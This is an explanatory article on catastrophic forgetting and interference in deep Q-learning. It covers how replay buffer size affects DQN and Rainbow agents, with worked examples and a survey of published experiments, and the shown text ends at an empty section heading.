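# Catastrophic forgetting in deep Q-learning with small replay buffers, and the methods used against it

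## How deep Q-learning works and why new updates overwrite old values

Catastrophic forgetting is the large, abrupt loss of earlier learning that can occur when a neural network trains on new material. The textbook chapter *Continual learning* credits McCloskey and Cohen with first recognising it in 1989, when they found that networks learning a new task tended to lose what they had learned from previous ones. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, notes that people, by contrast, mostly learn patterns one after another and do not need to see the old ones again to remember them. Roscow, Chua and colleagues (2021), in *Learning offline*, retell a common illustration called the "penguin problem". A network that has learned to classify living things by their characteristics is then trained on the penguin, a bird that swims and does not fly. Adjusting the weights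 to fit the penguin makes the network worse at classifying other birds. Interleaving the penguin with the birds it learned earlier prevents this.

Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to make decisions by trial and error, and it became famous through Atari video games. It also suffers from catastrophic forgetting, but the problem is harder to see because there is usually only one task, with no clear point where old material ends and new material begins. Cahill (2011), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Reinforcement-Learning Environments*, suggested forgetting as one explanation for the unexpectedly poor results that researchers often got when they combined neural networks with trial-and-error learning. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-efficient Reinforcement Learning with Value-based Knowledge Consolidation*, argue that forgetting within single tasks has had little attention because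 a large store of past experience masks it.

### States, actions and action values

Deep Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward (a single number) and arrives in a next state. These four items make up one transition. In an Atari game, the state is roughly what is on the screen, the action is a joystick movement and the reward is the change in score.

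The agent aims to maximize its total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps in the future keeps about 35% of its weight.

The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking that action there. If the agent knew the action values that go with the best possible play, it could simply pick the action with the highest value each time. Those values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, turns the condition into an update. After a transition from state s, by action a, to next state s′ with reward r, the agent changes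 its estimate as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The step size α sets how far each update moves the estimate, and the bracketed term is the error. The quantity r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is called the bootstrap target because it includes the agent's own estimate for a later state. The agent usually takes the action it currently estimates to be best, but occasionally acts at random so that it keeps trying alternatives.

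Forgetting is not a problem when Q-learning stores its estimates in a table with one entry for each state-action pair. Watkins showed that these estimates converge to the correct values if the agent tries every pair infinitely often and a few mild conditions hold.

### One network in place of the table

No table can hold an entry for every possible Atari screen, so *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) used a convolutional neural network instead, called a deep Q-network, or DQN. The network took in the last four frames, reduced to 84 by 84 grey-scale pixels, and gave one output per joystick action. The paper used the same architecture and settings for all seven games it tested, except that the agent skipped a different number of frames in one game.

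DQN's training loss is the squared gap between estimate and bootstrap target, averaged over a batch of transitions:

L(θ) = average of ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )²

θ stands for the network's weights and θ⁻ for an older copy of them. When a transition ends the game, there is no next state, so the target is just r. The gradient step treats the target as a constant and adjusts only the estimate. The procedure resembles supervised learning, but Mnih and colleagues point out that its targets depend on the network's weights, whereas supervised targets are fixed before learning begins.

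The older copy θ⁻ belongs to the target network, which became part of DQN in the version that Mnih's team published in 2015. It stays frozen for a set number of steps, then takes over the current weights, then freezes again. Neighbouring states look alike to the network, so without the frozen copy a step that raises the estimate for s would probably raise the estimate for s′ too, and with it the target that the first estimate was chasing. (MeDQN, a much later variant, gives the target network a second job by penalising new values that stray from it.)

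DQN also uses a single network for all actions, so every update, for any action in any state, changes largely the same weights. Mnih and colleagues preferred this design because a single pass through the network gives the values of all the actions. Long-Ji Lin, whose work on small neural networks was the source of DQN's replay method, had used a separate network for each action in some experiments. He warned that in a shared network, an update for one action also changes the values of the others through the common hidden units, "no matter whether it is desired or not".

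### The replay buffer

A replay buffer stores past transitions, from which the algorithm draws its training batches. The idea predates deep learning. Lin (1991) presented "experience replay" in a conference paper, *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, and Lin (1992) gave a fuller account in a journal article, *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. The 1992 article criticized the basic algorithms for using each experience once and then discarding it, which is wasteful when some experiences are rare and collecting others causes damage. Lin instead stored experiences and presented them to the learning algorithm again.

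Lin tested replay on a 25 by 25 grid in which the agent had to collect food and escape from four enemies. After each play, the agent replayed whole episodes drawn from the latest 100, with a strong preference for recent ones. It replayed 12 episodes at first, falling to 4 as training went on. Replay made learning significantly faster. In the first of two studies it made no significant difference to the agents' final performance, and in the second the gap between agents with and without replay seemed to be closing. Lin also thought that an agent could replay too much. If an action does harm four times in five, an agent that has only seen it do no harm, and replays that experience many times, will conclude that the action is safe.

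The 1992 paper presents replay mainly as a remedy for slow learning, though later writers tend to present it as a cure for forgetting. The 2013 DQN paper does not use the word "forgetting". Mnih and colleagues list three advantages of replay: the algorithm can use each transition in many updates, random draws break up the correlation between consecutive steps, and training averages over many past behaviours and so avoids oscillation or divergence. The third is the most closely related to forgetting, because averaging over past behaviours keeps old situations in the training data.

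Mnih and colleagues used a buffer that held the most recent one million frames. When it was full, each new transition replaced the oldest, and updates sampled uniformly from the transitions it held. They saw this as a limitation because the buffer did not distinguish important transitions from trivial ones. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) note in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* that work building on the 2015 DQN often kept its buffer size of one million transitions. With one gradient update for every four steps of play, the oldest transition in a full buffer of that size comes from the agent as it was 250,000 updates earlier.

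A million transitions take about 7 GB of memory, since one frame of 84 by 84 pixels at one byte per pixel takes 7,056 bytes. This assumes that the program stores each frame only once. Each state consists of four frames, and consecutive states share most of them, so storing both the state and the next state in full would take eight times as much memory. Lan and colleagues also give 7 GB for a million transitions in their 2023 experiments on Atari, where cutting the buffer to 100,000 transitions reduced its memory to 0.7 GB. The network itself takes under 3 MB at four bytes per weight, since the layer sizes of the 2013 version imply fewer than 700,000 weights.

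With DQN's settings, a smaller replay buffer shortens the period over which each transition is reused but does not change the average number of uses. A transition stays in the buffer for as many steps as the buffer has places. The algorithm makes one update every four steps and samples 32 transitions per update, so it draws each transition eight times on average before dropping it, whether the buffer holds a million transitions or a thousand. At four frames per step and 60 frames per second, those draws are spread over about 18.5 hours of game time with the larger buffer and about 67 seconds with the smaller one.

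### What one update does to other states

The effect of an update on a state that was not in the batch has a simple first-order formula. Write Q(x) for the network's output at an input x (a state together with an action), and g(x) for the gradient at x: the list of numbers that says how fast the output at x rises as each weight rises. Suppose that the algorithm trains on one input, x₁, towards a target y, by plain gradient descent on half the squared error. The weights then move by

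Δw = α (y − Q(x₁)) g(x₁)

To first order, a small movement Δw changes the output at any other input x by the inner product of g(x) with Δw. Putting the first expression into the second gives

change in Q(x) ≈ α × (y − Q(x₁)) × ⟨g(x), g(x₁)⟩

that is, step size times error times the inner product of the two gradients. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, derive this for a general loss by a Taylor expansion, and the terms left out are of the order of the squared weight change. For an optimiser that rescales the step separately for each weight, as DQN's does, the formula needs a matching rescaling inside the inner product, but its logic is the same.

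Only the last factor depends on x. It is called the neural tangent kernel, and it measures how much the network's outputs for two inputs depend on the same weights in the same direction. In a table, every entry is its own weight. The gradient of an entry is 1 for that entry and 0 for all others, so the inner product for two different entries is zero and updating one leaves the other unchanged. Lin wrote in 1992 that replaying poor actions did not harm a table but could harm a network, where an update for one state reaches "many or all of the possible input states".

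The same inner product also lets the network generalise, which is the reason for using one. An agent that has learned to dodge an enemy on the left of the screen should not have to learn this again when the enemy is three pixels higher. It can reuse what it learned only because the update for the first screen also changes the value of the second. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) treats interference as a form of generalisation between states, which can make learning unstable when an update at one state has too much influence on the others. The formula gives the size and direction of the change at x, but whether that change helps depends on the correct value at x, which the formula does not include.

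Driving the inner product to zero everywhere is therefore not a solution. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood argue that it should be nonzero at the trained input, so that the network can correct its mistakes, and close to zero at inputs "dissimilar" to it. At similar inputs it may be large. They propose an activation function that keeps updates local in this way. The difficulty is deciding which inputs count as dissimilar. In Pong, a frame where the ball is about to meet the paddle differs by only a few pixels from one where it has just slipped past, but the two have very different values.

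Some evidence also suggests that low interference can be a bad sign in temporal-difference learning, the family of bootstrapping methods that includes Q-learning. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) found that supervised networks with low interference tended to have a small gap between performance on training data and on new data, while temporal-difference networks with low interference tended to have a larger gap. They suspect that many of these temporal-difference networks are memorising. This correlation does not show that reducing interference causes worse generalisation, but it is a reason not to judge a method by its interference score alone.

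### A worked example with two states

An example with two states and two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Each state has only one action and therefore one value, which is the inner product of the state's features and the weights. State A has features (1, 0) and state B has features (0.6, 0.8). The weights are (10, 0), which gives Q(A) = 10 and Q(B) = 6. The episode ends after the action in either state, with a reward of 10 in A and 0 in B, so A's value is already correct and B's is 6 too high.

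The agent now visits only B. For a linear function, the gradient is the feature vector, so the inner product of the two gradients is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. With a step size of 0.1, the first update has an error of −6. It lowers Q(B) by 0.6, to 5.4, and Q(A) by 0.1 × 6 × 0.6 = 0.36, to 9.64. Every later update also lowers Q(A) by 0.6 for each point it lowers Q(B). When Q(B) reaches 0, the weights are (6.4, −4.8) and Q(A) is 6.4, more than a third below its correct value, even though the agent has not visited A during these updates.

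The model has enough capacity to get both values right, since the weights (10, −7.5) give Q(A) = 10 and Q(B) = 6 − 6 = 0. Training on B alone doesn't reach these weights because every point on a whole line of weights gives Q(B) = 0 and therefore zero loss on B. Gradient descent stops at the point on that line nearest to where it began, and only data about A could move it along the line to the weights that are right for both.

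Training on stored samples of A can restore its value. Suppose the algorithm trains on A until Q(A) is correct, then on B until Q(B) is correct, and keeps alternating. Returning to A moves the weights to (10, −4.8), which restores Q(A) but raises Q(B) to 2.16. Returning to B brings Q(B) back to 0 and lowers Q(A) to 8.70, so A's error is now 1.30, down from 3.6. Each further round reduces the error to 36% of its previous size (the square of 0.6), and after six rounds Q(A) is within 0.01 of its correct value. Training on batches drawn at random from both states leads to the same final weights, (10, −7.5), without the visible swings.

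If the buffer is so small that A's transition is gone before the agent returns to A, nothing corrects the first change to Q(A), which stays at 6.4 until the next visit. If the agent then spends a long time around A, Q(B) climbs again. This cycle can continue for as long as the visits come in long blocks, even though one set of weights could fit both values.

The example is an easy case for replay because both transitions end the episode, so their targets are actual rewards and cannot drift. If a third state C leads to A with no reward, and γ is 0.9, C's correct value is 9. Once Q(A) has fallen to 6.4, C's bootstrap target is 5.76, and replaying C's stored transition trains Q(C) towards the wrong value. The error at A therefore spreads to C, even though C may share no features with B. Replay repairs this error only if the buffer also still holds A's transition, which contains the reward.

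### Why one unchanging task gives a shifting stream of data

Several things cause an agent to spend long stretches in one part of a real game, as it did at B in the example, even though the rules never change.

Consecutive steps resemble one another. Seaquest runs at 60 frames per second, and an agent that repeats each action for four frames makes 15 decisions per second. A minute of play therefore yields 900 transitions, which mostly show the same few submarines. An agent that learns from them in order trains on one small region of the game at a time.

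The training data also shifts because it depends on the agent's behaviour, which changes as the agent learns. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent for which moving left has the highest estimated value, so that most of its training samples come from the left-hand side. If moving right becomes the highest-valued action, most samples then come from the right. Their exploration schedule changed the data more slowly, as the share of random actions fell steadily from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. The data also changes as the agent improves. Once it learns to clear the first screen of a game, it begins to see the second and spends less of its time in the situations it started with.

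Finally, the targets change during training, because every improvement in the estimate for a later state changes the target for the states before it. The same stored transition can have a target of 2 early in training and 7 later. The target network keeps the targets fixed between refreshes, so they change in jumps rather than gradually. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood conclude that reinforcement learning needs continual learning abilities, meaning the ability to learn from a changing stream of data, "even in single-task setups".

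A large buffer deals well with correlated data and narrow coverage, because a batch drawn at random from a million transitions mixes many episodes and many versions of the agent. It does not directly address moving targets, because the algorithm recomputes the targets from the target network each time it draws a transition. Shrinking the buffer therefore brings back the first two problems, while the third is present even with a large buffer.

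### Forgetting and the changes that resemble it

Several things can happen to a value that the agent once estimated correctly, or seemed to, and researchers who study forgetting need to distinguish between them.

Churn is any change, after an update, in the network's outputs for states outside the training batch, whether the change makes them better or worse. The first update on B caused churn when it moved Q(A) from 10 to 9.64. Churn counts as interference when it makes the estimate worse, as it did here, though usage varies, and Bengio, Pineau and Precup also call helpful changes "constructive" interference. Catastrophic forgetting is interference that accumulates into a large and abrupt loss. A drop of 0.36 is too small to count, but a drop from 10 to 6.4 during one long stay at B comes closer.

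If A's true value had instead been 5, and the 10 an early mistake, the same updates on B would have cut A's error from 5 to 1.4, and we would call the result generalisation. Early in training, most of a Q-network's values are wrong, so much of the change in them is correction. The environment can also change. Lin held that replay is useful only if the laws governing the environment stay the same or change slowly, because otherwise past experiences become irrelevant or even harmful. An agent in a changed game should give up some of its old values, and a buffer full of old transitions will slow this down.

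Loss of plasticity, a reduced ability to learn anything new, is a separate fault from forgetting. When a network forgets, it learns B's value but makes A's value less accurate in the process. When a network has lost plasticity, training on B barely changes B's value. Forgetting occurs when the inner product between the gradients at two different inputs is too large. The gradient formula also shows one way a network can lose plasticity. If the gradient at the trained input is close to zero, for example because the hidden units have stopped responding to any input, its inner product with itself is also close to zero, and the error barely changes. A network can have both faults at once, and a falling score is not enough to distinguish them.

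In practice, nobody knows the true action values of an Atari game, so researchers can see a network's predictions change but have to infer whether the changes did harm. Mnih and colleagues found that the score was a poor guide because it varied widely between evaluations, since a small change in the weights can send the agent into different parts of the game. They preferred to track the highest predicted action value in each of a fixed set of states, averaged over those states, and this average rose smoothly. But it can rise smoothly even while the network loses and relearns individual values, and it would also rise if the network were increasingly overestimating them.

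Interference changes what the agent does only when it changes which action has the highest value. If the two best actions in a state have values of 10 and 7 and interference lowers both by 3.6, the agent still chooses the same action. If their values are 10 and 9.9, interference of a few tenths can reverse the choice when it affects the two unevenly. Such near-ties are common in fast games, where a single action seldom matters much, so modest interference can keep switching the preferred action back and forth while the values barely change.

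## What happens when only the size of the replay buffer changes

A direct way to test for forgetting is to shrink the replay buffer, keep the rest of the agent the same, and measure how much its score falls. If replaying stored transitions helps the agent retain values it learned earlier, an agent with a small buffer should do worse, and it usually does. But some agents also do worse with a very large buffer, and at least one did nearly as well without a buffer.

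### One task learned with a table and with a network

In *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, Zhang and Sutton (2017) ran Q-learning with buffers of 100 to 1,000,000 transitions on three tasks. In a grid world, the agent lost one point at every step, so it had to find a short path around some walls to a fixed goal. In Lunar Lander, the agent received the state of a landing craft as eight numbers and chose among four actions. In Pong, the agent read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen, so it did not have to learn to interpret images. The agent drew ten transitions from the buffer at every step. They compared this agent with online Q-learning, which has no buffer and uses each transition once, as it arrives.

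The grid world is the most useful of these tasks for studying forgetting because it is small enough to store the Q-values in a table, where updating one value doesn't interfere with the others. With a table, the smallest buffer, which held 100 transitions, worked best, and learning slowed as the buffer grew to 100,000. Online Q-learning also solved the task, in about 1,000 episodes.

When a network of 50 hidden units replaced the table, the result for small buffers reversed. The online agent and the agent with a buffer of 100 learned nothing. The agent with a buffer of 10,000 learned quickly, while those with 100,000 or more failed to find the best path. Zhang and Sutton expected the small buffers to fail, reasoning that the network over-fits recent transitions and so forgets what it learned from earlier ones.

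That explanation is plausible, since a buffer of 100 was plenty for the tabular agent. The network received a separate input for each position, so no two positions shared input weights, but they all shared the output weights and could interfere there. However, Zhang and Sutton did not check whether the network had ever learned the values it had supposedly forgotten. The network agent also differed from the tabular agent in its optimiser and its target network. Zhang and Sutton tuned one learning rate per task for all buffer sizes, so the rate may have been too high for the smallest buffers.

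In Lunar Lander, using a network with 100 hidden units, the online agent performed close to the best. A buffer of 100 transitions also did well, and 1,000 was the best size, but agents with buffers of 100,000 or more transitions failed to solve the task. The results in Pong resembled those in the grid world, but no agent solved the game, which Zhang and Sutton attributed to the small network.

### Why a large buffer can slow learning

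Forgetting cannot explain why large buffers slowed the table down. Zhang and Sutton's explanation is delay. Suppose that the agent draws one transition per step from a full buffer of m transitions. The chance that it replays a new transition within k steps, for k up to m, is

1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

If the agent samples one transition uniformly at each step, the chance that it samples a new transition at least once in 100 steps is 63% with a buffer of 100 and 0.01% with a buffer of a million. Until a rare and important transition is sampled, the agent keeps acting and collecting data as if it had not happened.

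A buffer that never fills also replays early experience more often than later experience, so the agent spends much of its training on the poor play of its first episodes. Zhang and Sutton's runs lasted fewer than a million steps, so their largest buffer discarded nothing. When the agent draws ten transitions per step uniformly from all those collected so far, a transition collected a fraction f of the way through a run is drawn about 10 × ln(1/f) times by the end. A transition collected 1% of the way through is drawn about 46 times, one from the halfway point about 7 times, and one from the 90% point about once.

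Zhang and Sutton's remedy, combined experience replay, always adds the newest transition to the batch. The agent draws nine transitions at random and takes the latest as the tenth. In the tabular case, agents then learned at similar speeds with all buffer sizes, and those with large buffers were now slightly ahead. The method also sped up the network's learning in the grid world and helped agents with large buffers in Lunar Lander, but it made little difference in Pong. Zhang and Sutton called it "only a workaround". It reduces the delay before new transitions are used, but it doesn't keep old ones in the buffer any longer.

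### A model with two weights

Liu and Zou (2017), in *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning*, also found that a buffer can be too small or too large, and they built a simple model to show why. An agent stands at a position x on a line and moves 0.01 left or right at each step. Its reward is a linear function of its new position, and the agent has two weights, which estimate the function's slope and intercept. The discount factor is 0, so the target is the reward. If e₁ is the error in its slope estimate and e₂ the error in its intercept estimate, the agent's prediction at x is wrong by e₁x + e₂.

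Liu and Zou replaced the random batches with an average over the whole buffer, and the separate updates with continuous change. This gives two differential equations, where m is now the batch size and α the step size:

de₁/dt = −mα × average of x(e₁x + e₂) over the buffer

de₂/dt = −mα × average of (e₁x + e₂) over the buffer

The buffer's size affects learning only through the positions the buffer contains. If the intercept is already right, the slope error shrinks at a rate proportional to the average of x² over the buffer. The agent starts at −5 and moves right, passing zero after 500 steps. Until it reaches zero, its oldest transitions are the furthest from zero and produce the largest corrections, so keeping them speeds up learning. Well past zero, the newest transitions produce the largest corrections, and the old ones lower the average. The best buffer size therefore depends on how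 long the agent trains, even though every update moves the slope in the right direction. If only the intercept is wrong, buffer size has no effect.

A different problem appears when both weights are wrong. Liu and Zou started with errors of e₁ = −0.1 in the slope and e₂ = 0.5 in the intercept, which make the prediction at −5 too high by 1. In their approximate solution for the first stage of training, the errors become about 0.09 and 0.46. The prediction at −5 is now right, but the slope has overshot and the intercept has hardly improved. At +5, where the agent has not yet been, the prediction was right by luck at the start and is now wrong by 0.92. This is interference, with the same cause as in the two-state example.

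A larger buffer holds a wider range of positions, which reduces the overshooting but can slow the average update. With a batch of 10, the combined error after 1,000 steps was lowest for a buffer of about 250 transitions. With batches above 20, larger buffers were always better. The equations closely matched simulations of the same game, but a straight line with two weights is much simpler than a deep network.

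Liu and Zou also trained DQN on three standard control tasks, and the best buffer size differed between them. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a larger buffer was always better, up to 40,000 transitions, which was enough to store every transition. On MountainCar, the best size was around 50,000, and both 20,000 and 150,000 were worse. On Acrobot, a relatively small buffer worked best.

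In a follow-up experiment, the agent adjusted the buffer size itself. Every 20 steps, it checked its error on the oldest transitions, then enlarged the buffer if the error had grown and shrank it otherwise. On CartPole, starting with a buffer of 100 transitions, the adaptive agent beat the average result for a fixed buffer in 71% of trials. On MountainCar the figure was 62% or 86%, depending on the starting size, and on Acrobot it was at least 95%. A growing error on old transitions is a reasonable warning sign of forgetting but does not prove it, because the error also grows when the bootstrap target moves.

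### Separating the number of transitions from their age

A larger buffer contains more transitions, but it also contains older ones, from earlier versions of the agent. Fedus and colleagues tried to separate the two, using three quantities:

- Replay capacity is the number of transitions in the buffer.
- The age of the oldest policy is the number of gradient updates since the agent collected the oldest transition in the buffer.
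- The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per transition collected.

For a full buffer, the replay ratio equals the age of the oldest policy divided by the buffer's capacity. DQN's standard settings give 250,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.25. Changing only the capacity leaves the ratio at 0.25, so the age of the oldest policy changes in proportion. Changing either capacity or age alone requires changing the ratio.

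Fedus and colleagues varied only the replay buffer's capacity in Rainbow, a stronger agent based on DQN, and tested it on 14 Atari games with three runs per game. The table shows the median change in performance relative to standard Rainbow for three of the five capacities they tested.

| Age of oldest policy (updates) | 100,000 transitions | 1,000,000 transitions | 10,000,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
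| 25,000 | −31.9% | +16.9% | not run |
| 250,000 | −70.0% | 0 (standard) | +18.3% |
| 2,500,000 | −78.1% | −56.8% | +28.7% |
| 25,000,000 | −74.9% | −77.4% | −54.6% |

Agents generally did better when the buffer held more transitions of the same maximum age, or fresher transitions at the same capacity. The main exception is in the right-hand column, where the agent with fresher data did worse. Fedus and colleagues traced this to Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are very rare and agents that learned only from recent policies did not seem to find them.

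Every agent in the table received the same number of gradient updates, so those with a lower replay ratio played more. The agent with 100,000 transitions and an oldest policy of 250,000 updates made 2.5 updates per transition, so it saw only a tenth as much of the game as standard Rainbow. Some of its 70% loss must come from having less experience. The cells with a ratio of 0.25 are the fair comparison for buffer size alone, and they show performance changes of −31.9%, 0 and +28.7% from the smallest buffer to the largest. In a separate game-by-game comparison, cutting Rainbow's buffer from a million to 100,000 transitions lowered its median performance by 24.6%.

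The smallest buffer in these experiments held 100,000 transitions, almost two hours of play at 15 decisions per second. It was a thousand times the size of the buffer with which Zhang and Sutton's network failed to learn the grid world. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about buffers smaller than 100,000 transitions. Later work on Atari has used smaller ones. For example, *Endpoint Replay* (2026), a method for compressing the buffer, used recency buffers of 20,000 transitions as one of its baselines.

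### Why Rainbow gains from a larger buffer and DQN does not

When Fedus and colleagues enlarged the replay buffer from one million to ten million transitions, plain DQN's performance changed by only 0.1%, while Rainbow's rose by 28.7%. They separately tested each of the four components that their version of Rainbow adds to DQN, and only n-step returns made a material difference.

An n-step return uses several observed rewards before it turns to the network's own estimate. With n = 3, the target is

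r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the state three steps later. Adding this to DQN turned the effect of the larger buffer into a gain of 24.8%. The other three additions gave changes of between −3.0% and +1.5%. Removing n-step returns from Rainbow had the opposite effect, turning its gain into a loss of 2.3%, whereas Rainbow without any one of the other components still gained at least 17%.

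One possible reason is that an n-step target depends less on the network's estimate, which it multiplies by γ³ instead of γ. Fedus and colleagues tested this by giving one-step DQN the same smaller multiplier, and it gained nothing from a larger buffer. They found more support for an explanation based on noise. An n-step return varies more because it adds up several rewards that depend on chance and on the agent's actions. A larger and more diverse buffer can help average out this variation. When the researchers removed a source of randomness from the games, the gains from a larger buffer shrank but did not disappear.

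Fedus and colleagues point out that the contents of a small buffer can vary widely when the agent's behaviour changes quickly, which may be especially harmful when the targets are noisy. Some of Rainbow's drop in performance with a buffer of 100,000 transitions may therefore come from noise rather than forgetting.

Their DQN result also conflicts with that of Zhang and Sutton, who found that very large buffers hurt performance. Training length may explain some of the difference. Zhang and Sutton's largest buffer never filled, so it kept the agent's earliest experience until training ended, while the Atari runs were long enough to fill a buffer of ten million transitions several times.

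### A sweep that measured forgetting

These studies inferred forgetting from performance, if they considered it at all. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, varied DQN's buffer size on CartPole and measured forgetting directly. Their measure assumes that an agent should learn nothing new from data that merely repeats its own predictions, so if training on such data changes those predictions on average, the agent has forgotten something. In practice, they copied the agent many times, trained each copy for 40 more steps and compared the copies' average predictions with the original's.

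Sanati and colleagues found that forgetting was high and unstable with small buffers, lowest at intermediate sizes, and moderate with very large buffers. Performance was also best at intermediate sizes. Liu and Zou had found no upper limit on useful buffer size in CartPole, but their largest buffer held 40,000 transitions, whereas Sanati and colleagues trained for 200,000 steps, so their buffers could hold much older data.

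This is better evidence than a score alone that small buffers cause forgetting, but some of the change in the copies' predictions may be ordinary learning. A Q-network does not predict rewards and next states separately, so the copies had to interact with the real environment. Sanati and colleagues found that their measure rose and fell with the training error, as we would expect if it partly reflects new learning. They interpret the same pattern as a sign that the agent uses forgetting to make room for new information.

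### What else changes when the buffer shrinks

A smaller buffer makes the transitions in each batch more alike. Two random draws from a full buffer are on average a third of its length apart. At 15 decisions per second, that is about six hours of play in a buffer of a million transitions and two seconds in a buffer of a hundred. A batch from the smaller buffer may show a single falling ball in slightly different positions, so its errors will tend to push the weights in the same direction.

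A smaller buffer also covers less of the game. If the agent acts at random 10% of the time, a buffer of a million transitions holds about 100,000 random actions, while a buffer of 100 holds about ten. An event that occurs once in 5,000 steps will be missing from a buffer of 1,000 about four-fifths of the time. The agent may then fail to learn the value of that event, and the effect on its score would look much like forgetting.

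Each transition is still used the same number of times on average, but with a small buffer these uses fall within a shorter period, which makes overfitting more likely. A network that overfits closely matches the few transitions in the buffer but gives poor values for states it has never seen, whereas forgetting affects states whose values it had already learned. Both can happen at once, and Zhang and Sutton use both to explain the grid-world results.

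However, the transitions in a small buffer come from policies close to the current one, which often helps. In *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), favouring recent transitions raised DQN's average score over training by 18.9% compared with uniform sampling, across 56 Atari games in a setting with little replay. The benefit of newer data may therefore hide part of the damage from forgetting when the buffer shrinks.

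Finally, a small buffer retains less of the past, which is the effect most directly related to forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) reports that with a buffer of 10,000 transitions, the agent's many deaths pushed out its few successes, and the experimenters settled on 50,000. The paper mentions this as a tuning choice and gives no scores comparing the two sizes. The loss of those successes from the buffer also doesn't establish that the network forgot them, because a network can retain a value after the transition it was learned from is gone.

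Results from other algorithms suggest that a small buffer can hurt performance even when the loss of old experience is not the cause. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024) found that SAC, TD3 and PPO all performed worse with smaller buffers, over 30 runs each. SAC and TD3 replay old experience much as DQN does. PPO discards its data after each round of updates whatever its buffer size, so a lack of data from much earlier policies cannot explain why it did worse. Noisier and more correlated batches are a likelier cause.

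### What a drop in return says about forgetting

A drop in return, the total reward per episode, shows that the agent depended on something the larger buffer provided, but not what that was. The case for forgetting is stronger when Q-learning with a table still works with the same small buffer, as it did in the grid world, because this rules out a need for more stored data. It is stronger still when changing the network removes the drop while the buffer stays small, as Lan and colleagues found with elephant activation functions in 2025.

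An unchanged return does not rule out forgetting either, because interference can change the agent's value estimates without changing which actions it chooses. An agent may also relearn what it lost before the loss does much harm. This could have happened in Lunar Lander, where every episode is a new attempt at the same landing and the online agent soon met similar states again.

The score cannot show whether the network lost a value or never learned it, but a fairly simple experiment could. The experimenter would save each transition as it leaves the buffer, never train on it again, and compare the network's value for it with the rewards that an agent following the current policy collects from that state and action. If the network has forgotten, its error should be small when the transition leaves the buffer and grow afterwards. If the cause is poor coverage or overfitting, the error may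 never have been small.

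## Measuring interference inside a single task

Some researchers have tried to observe the overwriting directly instead of inferring forgetting from a falling score. One approach is to give a stalled agent a new network and see whether it starts to improve again.

### A fresh agent that starts where the old one stalled

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms with enemies and obstacles, and points are rare. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, trained a Rainbow agent on it with a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent's score levelled off at 6,600 points.

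They then started a second agent from the point in the game where the first had stopped. It had the same architecture but its own weights, so training it could not overwrite what the first agent had learned about the earlier rooms. The second agent reliably made further progress, and after repeated restarts the highest score was 14,500. Fedus and colleagues call this the Memento observation, after the film about a man with amnesia.

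The second agent did equally well whether it began with random weights or with a copy of the first agent's weights. Its success with the copied weights shows that the stalled network could learn the later rooms once it no longer had to play the earlier ones.

Fedus and colleagues tested two other explanations for the plateau. They trained the original agent for longer, and widened its network to the capacity of two agents. Neither change reliably took it past 6,600, whether the agent used one-step, 3-step or 10-step returns. A lack of exploration doesn't seem to explain the plateau either, since the original agent's buffer contained transitions with scores above 6,600. They argue that the agent could not learn values for the new region without damaging its values for the old one. The agent then stopped reaching the new region, and the high-scoring transitions dropped out of the buffer.

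### Gains across the Atari games

Fedus and colleagues repeated the test on the full set of Atari games. They took one episode from each trained agent, found the moment when it first reached its highest score, and started a fresh agent from there. These agents had no exploration bonus.

| Change | Median change in score |
|---|---|
| Fresh Rainbow agent, one starting state | +25.0% |
| Fresh Rainbow agent, several starting states | +11.9% |
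| Fresh DQN agent, one starting state | +17% |
| Original Rainbow agent, trained twice as long | +3.3% |
| Rainbow agent with twice the network capacity | +7.4% |

The fresh Rainbow agent improved the score in 75% of the games. It needed only 5 million frames to match the original agent's median gain from an extra 200 million. When it failed to improve the score, the cause was usually a bad starting state, such as one it could not escape. Using several starting states avoided some of these failures and improved the score in more games, but the median gain was smaller because the agent had to cope with more varied situations. The figure for the larger network is uncertain, since the paper's appendix reports no median gain, but both figures are well below 25%.

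A fresh agent also has an advantage unrelated to interference. It trains only on the part of the game where the old agent was weak, whereas the old agent had to play through the earlier part in every episode. Doubling the old agent's training does not remove this advantage, because many of the extra frames go to the earlier part. A better control would start the old agent at the plateau in some episodes and at the beginning in others. If the old agent still failed to improve, the likely cause would be that one network had to hold values for both parts of the game.

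An earlier workshop talk on the same observation, *MEMENTO* (2019), adds some evidence that the network was large enough to hold all the values. Giving each score range its own value model improved learning on Montezuma's Revenge, and the researchers could then distil these models into one agent of the original size by training a single network to reproduce the models' outputs. As in the two-state example, a suitable set of weights apparently existed, but ordinary training did not find it.

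### Whether a large buffer prevented interference

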